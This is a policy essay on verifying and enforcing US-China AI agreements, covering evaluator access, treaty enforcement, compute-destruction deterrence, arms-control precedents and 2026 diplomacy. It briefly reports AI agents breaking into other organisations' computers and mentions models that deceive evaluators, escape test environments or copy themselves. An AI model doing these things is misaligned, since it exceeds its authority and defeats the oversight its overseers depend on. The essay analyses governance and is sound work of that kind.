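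Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, the dismissals might well discourage other employees from speaking.

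The companies and evaluators have also argued over what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised editorial independence. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control in early October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said the report was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

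The terms for Apollo Research are better than those of the summer review. METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it. Apollo Research may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish something it learned from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to give the statement, Apollo Research can tell readers.

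That right would be useful in a treaty too, because a verifier who is refused something learns where to look next. But the assessors still had to agree their scope with OpenAI, which can withhold data to protect its security or intellectual property. The auditors in the MIRI draft could detect a withheld method or an unreported incident only if they could choose interviewees and records without the laboratory's approval.

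## Responding to a violation

A laboratory's refusal to hand over records tells an auditor something, but the laboratory loses nothing unless there is a penalty for refusing. A promise to disclose is enforceable only if the parties agree in advance what counts as a breach, who decides whether one has occurred, how long the decision may take and what the penalty will be.

Refusing to disclose has to count as a breach too. Suppose a state would have to give up 100,000 chips if inspectors found a hidden training run, but would receive only a formal complaint for keeping the inspectors out. A guilty state would keep them out. To prevent this, the parties could agree that refusing past a fixed deadline carries the same penalty as the suspected violation. An innocent state may also have secrets to protect, so it would need another way to answer the suspicion, such as an inspection under rules that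 shield unrelated equipment. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly does this by forbidding states to deliberately conceal activities from each other's satellites and other monitoring, and by making mistreatment of a whistleblower a violation in itself.

The parties can also agree on some responses before anyone knows whom they will affect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable levels of capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, that would trigger a required response, such as a halt to development or tighter security. These triggers would cover only the dangers that negotiators foresaw.

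The penalty has to be large if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a hidden project is worth 10 to a government, and its rival has one chance in four of discovering it. If the government keeps the benefit even after discovery, the penalty has to be more than 40. If the response also takes the benefit away, a penalty of just over 30 is enough.

The rival must also detect the violation, judge it and respond before the violator gains something that nobody can take back. For example, 300,000 hidden H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under ten days. If the rival noticed on the third day and needed one day to act, it would have less than six days to decide. After that, the violator could copy the finished weights to another site and would keep them even if the rival destroyed the chips.

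### Responses from questions to force

| Response | Who can apply it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and formal complaints | Any party | Yes |
| Challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice | The treaty's governing council, if the host state admits the inspectors | Mostly, but inspectors cannot forget secrets they have seen |
| Suspension of a site | The host government, or a rival that controls a switch in the chips | Yes, unless the switch disables the chips for good |
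| Loss of chip supply or market access | Countries that make the chips or the machines for making them, and countries with large markets | Yes, but the target may have built its own industry by then |
| Economic sanctions | Any state alone, or the UN Security Council on behalf of all members | Yes, apart from the trade already lost |
| Sabotage, seizure or military force | Any state with the means | Rarely |

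Asking questions is easy, and it is often enough when a company has made an honest mistake. Cutting off chips or trade is too slow to stop a violation already under way, since a state with 300,000 hidden chips can finish its training run without buying more. The threat of a cutoff matters more to a government that plans years ahead. Even then it may fail, as sanctions did with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme. The Security Council cannot help against either of the main parties, because the United States and China can both veto its resolutions.

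Suspending a site is the most promising response between an inspection and an attack, because it can be quick and reversible. Scher and colleagues describe two ways for a rival to do this, although their draft does not require either. Each country could have a kill switch that permanently shuts off the other's chips. Or the chips could need a licence that several countries have to keep renewing, so that they stop if any one country withholds approval.

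The licence is safer because the countries can renew it after a false alarm. If each licence lasted a week, a violator could keep computing for up to a week after its rival stopped approving renewals. A one-hour licence would stop the chips much sooner, but a broken communication link could then shut down honest data centres. Neither method affects hidden chips that lack the mechanism.

### Complaints and protective actions in the MIRI draft

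Under the MIRI draft, any party can start a dispute by notifying the treaty's Executive Council and the state it suspects. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose five because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the Council can ask the treaty's technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. A party with credible information can also request an inspection directly. Once the Council has ordered one, the host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave.

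An inspection should work fairly well for finding chips. A site with 5,000 H100s, eight to a server, would contain 625 servers, which would be hard to carry past a search. But the staff could erase the records in much less than a day, so the inspection would provide weaker evidence of what the chips had computed.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If intelligence agencies suspected 100 buildings equally and only one contained a covert project, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it. If the project occupied ten of the buildings, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 90%. The limit protects states from harassment, but it favours a violator who can fit everything into one building.

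A bigger weakness is that the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection on its own territory unless the accused state has to abstain. The 24-hour deadline starts only after the Council has agreed.

Both countries would also run their own verification programmes, and the technical body would have to give them all the information it received. Each could therefore reach its own conclusion about the other without the Council, but it would still need the Council's approval to send inspectors into a suspected building.

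If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. A party may also take protective actions without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to do so. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions or visa bans.

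The draft limits how a state may use force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The state must also publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can treat misuse as a violation. Many treaties would leave these terms unstated, but Scher and colleagues include them because they think a clear threat deters better.

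The other parties would promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. This promise looks unreliable, because a government whose rival had just bombed its data centres would probably deny the violation and so have no reason to think the promise applied.

The procedure is fast enough for small violations. A group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while an inspection could begin six days after a complaint if the Council agreed at once. In those six days, however, 300,000 hidden H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60 times the cap. Exceeding the cap would not necessarily produce superintelligence, so the inspectors might still arrive in time, but nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require.

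A state could also leave the treaty openly by giving 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms would give the other parties plenty of time to respond, but a government planning a quick breakout would have no reason to give notice.

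### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on a much more severe penalty. Each country puts most of its AI chips where the other can destroy them, so that the deal can be what Astral Codex Ten calls "trustless", meaning it should hold even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's broadly sympathetic critique of the plan, describes the arrangement. Under it, the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China builds its data centres in Canada and depends on messages from the United States in the same way. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centres. The violator can then do the same.

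A government could respond very quickly, since it only has to stop sending messages, but detecting and judging a violation is harder. Forethought is mainly worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Plan A holds back new methods from about 2030 but lets compute grow. Forethought reads the plan as letting the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, with each tenfold increase making an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

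The table assumes that the explosion would have taken a year with 2030 compute. It compares that time with a six-day procedure like the one in the MIRI draft.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion | Time taken by a six-day procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 12 months | 2% of the explosion |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41% of the explosion |
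| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | Ten times as long as the explosion |

These figures treat the world's compute as a single stock. Forethought puts the US share at 35% in 2040, compared with 80% before the deal, so an American intelligence explosion would take about a day instead of 14 hours. That would still be too little time for governments to meet and agree on a response. Under Plan A, governments would have less time to respond each year, even if their inspectors got no worse.

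A violator could also start with a large advantage, because companies would have published many powerful methods that the governments had banned. It could use all of them at once. If it had been copying its weights and new methods to another site, it would still have them after its rival destroyed the data centres, and it would be ahead in the race to rebuild.

The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or be ready to defend its data centres with troops. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the country that hosts its chips. This would help while only two countries mattered. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

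Forethought's biggest concern is that a government might detect a violation in time and still do nothing. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, if the United States committed a violation, China would not destroy American data centres because the United States would destroy China's in return.

Suppose losing its data centres would harm China by 100 units, while an American superintelligence would harm it by 1,000. Destroying the American data centres and losing its own would then be worthwhile for China only if this lowered the chance of that superintelligence by more than ten percentage points. If the Americans had already copied their model weights elsewhere, the attack might not lower the chance that much.

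China could even end up further behind. Each country would keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Forethought calculates that the destruction would reduce China's chip stock from about half the size of America's to a tenth. To keep the violator from rebuilding quickly, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader would accept such losses only if convinced that an intelligence explosion would endanger China whoever controlled it.

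Forethought suggests that the two countries could eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the delay and the temptation to do nothing, but it would make false alarms far more dangerous. If a real violation occurred in 5% of years, and the system detected 95% of them but raised a false alarm in 5% of the other years, half of its alarms would be false. An automatic suspension that people could later lift would be a much better response to such alarms than an automatic bombing.

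Forethought would rather start by limiting compute and letting methods improve slowly, despite the greater risk from leaked methods. Governments could add compute later if this worked badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a kind of deterrence that does not require a treaty. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the threat already exists.

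thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A sets up the means of destruction in advance, while under MAIM each state has to find its own way to attack. The MIRI draft also permits sabotage, but only against activities that break its rules, and a state that uses it has to justify itself to the Council.

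MAIM avoids some of Plan A's problems. A state that sabotages a rival does not automatically lose its own data centres, so it may be more willing to act. It can also start with something small, such as corrupting one training run, and does not need a council to agree first.

Detection is the weak point because, without declarations or inspectors, a state has to learn about a dangerous project through espionage. A rival that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide or fortify its data centres. Small attacks may also cause very little delay. If a developer saves a copy of its model every day, a cyberattack that ruins the current version may set it back by only one day's training, plus the time needed to remove the intruder. Bombing the site would cause a much longer delay but could start a war.

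MAIM also leaves each state to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related objection to Plan A that applies at least as strongly to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can detect a missile launch by radar and knows that the other can too. There is no equivalent signal for an AI project that is about to become dangerous. The critique compares this to learning of a nuclear launch from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

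An unclear signal can make a state act too late or too soon. If a government thought it would have only a few days' warning of a rival's superintelligence, it might attack an ordinary project to be safe. Declarations would reduce this danger by showing what most data centres were doing. But they would also reveal targets, so a state that feared sabotage might not want to declare its data centres.

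### Whether Plan A can settle disagreements

Responding to violations also requires agreement on what the rules forbid. The critique's main objection is that Plan A explains in detail how governments will see each other's research and could destroy each other's compute, but has no procedure for deciding which research to prohibit. Each government regulates its own companies. If the governments disagree, they bargain until most of them, weighted by their power, accept a rule.

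The critique argues that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Under Plan A, a failed negotiation could end with both countries losing much of their economies. A government would want to know what happens before that point and, according to the critique, probably would not sign without an answer.

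The critique also argues that the gap would be hard to fill. With two equal partners, nobody can break a tie. If other countries could vote, neither Washington nor Beijing would want them to have the deciding vote. And if the powerful simply bargain, there is little reason to expect the wise decisions that Plan A depends on.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen correctly, but would gladly adopt a better international procedure if someone proposed one that worked. The author argued that even without one, public research combined with the threat to compute would be a significant improvement on the present, when governments have neither.

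In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that openness helps to enforce any deal because people notice cheating sooner. Openness does speed up detection, at least for declared research, but it does not help two governments that see the same evidence and disagree about it. His argument is a reasonable defence of Plan A's results but a weaker one of its chances of adoption. In the same interview, he says the team behind the plan puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at roughly 5% to 20%.

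The critique's author answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. They would be accepting a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to avoid one that still seems vague. A rival could also use that power for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' compute. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president. A procedure for settling disputes would not remove either danger, but it would make an attack that skipped the procedure easier to recognise as a breach.

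### The 2031 dispute over continual learning

Plan A's scenario includes a dispute of this kind. In 2031 a Chinese company publishes promising early results on continual learning, or learning on the job, which existing safety cases could not cover. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, but American regulators and outside risk assessors want it banned.

The disagreement reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts one too. Regulators in each country then work out the details.

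The main problem is that the two sides disagree about whether what the company did is too dangerous. Inspections would not help much, because both sides know what it did. The governments probably have months to decide, because the company has only early results and would have to invest more to build a working system.

In Plan A, the dispute ends because both leaders come to prefer a shared ban. If Xi had refused, the company could have continued its research while the two leaders argued. The US president could have offered a concession on another issue, accepted the research, or threatened to destroy China's data centres even though America would lose its own. Few people would believe that threat if it were made over one company's early experiments.

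The MIRI draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve medium-sized training runs, so in a disagreement the Americans could block a Chinese run by not signing. Under Plan A, the United States needs Chinese consent to stop such a run.

The dispute could still stall over smaller runs, which need no approval. Because the draft permits research for specific applications, China might say that the company only wanted to improve factory robots. The United States could complain and would receive an explanation within five days. The technical body would then have to decide whether the research was for a specific application, and the Council could veto any change the body made to the definitions. If China used its seat to block a decision, the United States could tighten trade or visa rules, but it would struggle to justify an attack as proportionate.

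Under MAIM, the United States might not learn of the result until much later, because the company would have no duty to publish it. If American spies did find out, the government would have to decide whether a commercial experiment was part of a bid for world domination. If it sabotaged the company's computers, the researchers would still know the method. They would most likely continue the research in greater secrecy, while the United States started its own.

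A treaty could avoid some of this by specifying what happens while the parties disagree, so that no one has to break a tie. For example, it might allow either government to put a new method on hold for 90 days at all declared sites in both countries while a joint panel studied it. The hold would lapse unless both governments agreed to extend it.

Each government would be tempted to use holds against the other's companies, and four in a row would keep a method out of use for almost a year. The treaty could therefore allow each government only one hold per method. One hold would probably give enough time to study the company's early results in 2031. By 2040, if Forethought's estimates are right, a hold would work only if it began before anyone used the method at scale, because a violator might need less than a day.

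## What rival powers have accepted before and what they accept now

A state can respond to a violation only if it has evidence, and rivals have seldom let each other collect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to build fewer, but they will not sign if one side needs to see more of the other's forces than the other can safely show.

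Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after 1991, in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Algorithms make the trade-off worse because an inspector can memorise a training method and use it at home, whereas remembering a missile's length does not provide a missile. If a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory memorised a method that halved the compute needed for training, China could train as much as if its stock of AI chips had doubled.

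### Four precedents

| Agreement | What states disclosed | What they could shield |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The number, type and location of all the missiles it banned; visits to declared sites | Undeclared sites; most details of permitted missiles |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Weapon stocks, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals | Papers, equipment and computer screens unrelated to the inspection |
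| Nuclear safeguards, before and after Iraq | At first, nuclear material and the plants holding it; from 1997, also related research and manufacturing | Commercial secrets and knowledge that would help others build weapons |
| Draft protocol on biological weapons, 2001 | Laboratories and plants able to work with dangerous organisms | Commercial and biodefence secrets, though not well enough for Washington |

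The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy almost 2,700 missiles, and each side could visit the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed part of each large canister that left. In 1990, during a dispute over how the scanner should work, Soviet officials shipped some missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

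The United States was cautious too. It had proposed inspections of any suspected site, but dropped the idea in 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to accept it. The official reason was that a complete ban made such inspections less necessary. American intelligence agencies and weapons makers also disliked the thought of Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

The INF Treaty is a good model for counting chips. Its inspectors watched factory gates, which is much like tapping the cables that leave a data centre, since neither check requires going inside. But their job was easier, because any missile of a banned type was a violation, while a chip would break an AI agreement only if it were used for a banned computation. The inspections also ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it had to rely on intelligence that it was unwilling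 to reveal in full, and it left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention introduced managed access, in which inspectors work under negotiated rules that let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present, and limit inspectors to a random sample of buildings that they choose. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

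Two of these rules suit AI well. Inspectors could replay random segments of a training run, much as they choose buildings at random, and could use a program that reports only whether a banned method is present, much as they test only for listed chemicals. But inspectors of AI research could not allow computers to be covered up, because the evidence is inside them.

Chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before entering the site. In that time, a large hidden cluster could do far more training than the MIRI draft treaty allows. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be between hostile governments. When the United States joined, Congress gave the president power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

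Inspections in Iraq had a different weakness. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

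In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must admit inspectors to more places at short notice. It must also describe its research related to nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material, but the description can be general. An AI treaty could similarly require laboratories to declare their research topics, staff and compute budgets without explaining their methods. Inspectors could then compare these declarations with interviews and chip records.

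The inspectors' wider powers in Iraq also confirmed the fear that inspections reveal too much. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A Chinese or American laboratory would have reason to expect that inspections would be used to spy on it too.

Biological weapons are the closest parallel to algorithms. A dangerous culture fits in a small tube, the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and much of what matters is knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme. Negotiators later spent more than six years on a verification protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined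 cheat but might expose American companies' secrets and the country's defences against biological attack.

A treaty that relied on foreigners reading a laboratory's code could fail for the same reasons. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because frontier research still needs large numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than anything a secret biological laboratory needs. This advantage will shrink as algorithms improve.

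From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure a sealed container of nuclear weapons material and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors would not learn secrets. They built working prototypes, but no treaty has used them. The facilities proposed for checking AI training runs would similarly release only "yes" or "no".

China accepts chemical inspections and adopted a version of the Additional Protocol in 2002, although as a recognised nuclear power it can keep military sites out of it. But it has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Beijing still rejects three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A country that is behind in AI can make the same argument against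 a freeze. Established agreements are also lapsing. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI talks stopped for about two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them.

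At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". According to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said the dialogue's first session took place during the visit and that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes".

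Neither statement defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In early October, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that as far as he knew the channel was already running. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who staffed it or what would follow an alert. Both accounts are consistent with a working channel that has no agreed rules.

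The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his aims on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, give each side a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents, exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and keep the technology subject to human judgment. He proposed neither inspections nor limits on AI development.

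On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent listed an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The agreement extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it is very weak as arms control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because a person who approves every machine recommendation within a second looks the same on paper as one who considers each recommendation.

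The other results were vaguer. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The declaration Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin the same day, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

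Meanwhile, the competition over chips intensified. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few.

Military contacts have continued since. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that the American and Chinese militaries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but slowly, because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami that month.

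### What governments and companies say they want

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, rejects a slowdown because he thinks nobody could check whether China was complying. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he said in September (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He is largely right about today's tools, since Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules for data centres. But they thought five years of serious effort would change this, so his argument is also a reason to fund that work.

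Trump went further at the Shenzhen summit, opposing any "globalist regulation" of AI. Better inspection would not make such regulation more acceptable to him. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. Chan still considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

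Chinese experts close to the government also want to start small. Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In late September he proposed that China and the United States first develop a common language for AI risks. According to 최's Korean report on his article, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Liu said that neither side needed to share its core technologies or model weights. He wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of their best models are closed. Washington is unlikely to accept such one-sided transparency.

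Liu doubts that fixed red lines can work while the technology changes so fast, and prefers responses that adjust as the risks change. His colleague Li Yan, in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma and suggests incident notices together with red lines around high-risk behaviour. So even within one institute close to the Chinese state, researchers disagree about what an agreement should forbid.

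China may be better able to inspect its own companies than its secrecy toward other countries suggests. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. A newer national framework mentions models that deceive evaluators, escape their test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. Neither gives independent evaluators ongoing access to laboratories. Beijing could therefore learn a good deal about its companies' public models without being able to prove any of it to Washington.

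Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators came with a September essay by Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that frontier development should slow down if models outgrow the available safeguards, and proposed checkpoints for models that showed certain dangerous abilities. He also called for cooperation with China on safety. But he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

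The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* responded to the second message by calling the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher who follows Chinese technology policy, says on the podcast that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's progress is the problem. Chinese developers also have a lot to lose from limits on open-weight models, since about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones.

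Xi has offered other countries a different approach. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes his proposals to help developing countries build AI and create an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. 张 (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary in the Chinese business press, argues that most countries care more about getting AI at a reasonable price than about choosing between American and Chinese technology. A treaty that kept the best models in the two largest powers would give these countries little reason to report hidden chips on their territory.

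### Friedman's objection to sharing algorithms

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Dave Friedman, argues that better verification would not solve the main problem with Plan A, which is that the United States and China want incompatible things. Monitoring can show whether a state is keeping its commitments, but it cannot make them worth keeping to that state. In Friedman's view, the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms that would make it unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

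A simple example shows how far this is right. Suppose the American lead in methods is worth 100 to each country. The United States would lose 100 by sharing all its methods, and China would lose 100 by accepting a permanent lag. If the United States shared half, each would lose 50. Suppose also that each country gains 60 if the other fully complies with a limit on AI, and nothing if the other cheats.

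If each country sees a 50% chance that the other will comply, the agreement is worth 30 to each. They could not agree, because the United States would share at most 30% of its methods and China would insist on at least 70%. If verification raised the chance of compliance to 90%, the agreement would be worth 54 to each, and they could settle on any share from 46% to 54%. But if each valued full compliance at only 40, even perfect verification would leave no share that both could accept. Verification can therefore make an agreement possible when mistrust is the obstacle, but Friedman is right that it cannot do so when the benefits are too small.

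Supporters of Plan A could reply that the United States would give up less than it seems, because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months and methods spread anyway. But in September, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. The US government would be reluctant to agree to publish American methods while it regards their spread as theft.

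In Forethought's reading of Plan A, the American share of the world's compute falls sharply. The United States would therefore have a smaller lead in chips to rely on if it shared its methods.

It would be more promising to agree only on a compute cap and leave out algorithms, which would require much less disclosure. This would fit Liu's position that neither side need share core technologies. Beijing would still want compensation for accepting a limit while it was behind, and chips might be a better offer than algorithms. Friedman himself suggests relaxing export controls on conditions. If China broke the agreement, the United States could stop further chip deliveries, whereas it could never take back an algorithm it had shared. However, China would keep the chips it already had, and the new American rules on remote access show that Washington is tightening its controls.

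The plan also predicts that China's leaders will value an agreement more once they understand how dangerous superintelligence could be. Friedman thinks this mistakes disagreement for ignorance, since Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. That possibility also weakens his own argument, because access to American algorithms might then attract Beijing less than he supposes.

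The events of 2026 only modestly support the paper's argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, both governments created a channel for such incidents, but neither accepted any limit on its laboratories.

Friedman has other doubts that the arithmetic does not include. A US president would need Congress to pass laws, courts to uphold them, and perhaps the Senate to approve a treaty. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have some control over chips or the machines that make them, and would want something in return for their help. The plan also needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although many of the systems for checking them do not exist. The plan estimates a 3% to 15% chance that it will be adopted and, if it is, a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously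 impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the chance that the agreement would be adopted and still be working well after ten years is about 5%.

Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse, rather than one large bargain. He accepts managed access to declared civilian data centres, which goes well beyond anything the two governments have discussed in public.

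### Steps that need little trust

Even talks about safety involve a small trade-off between transparency and security. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to put to American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to be cautious. The first steps therefore have to be useful even if each side tells the other very little.

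Agreeing on definitions requires governments to disclose almost nothing. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Liu suggests deciding what counts as dangerous autonomy, which behaviour amounts to a security incident, and when growing risks should lead a developer to slow or stop training.

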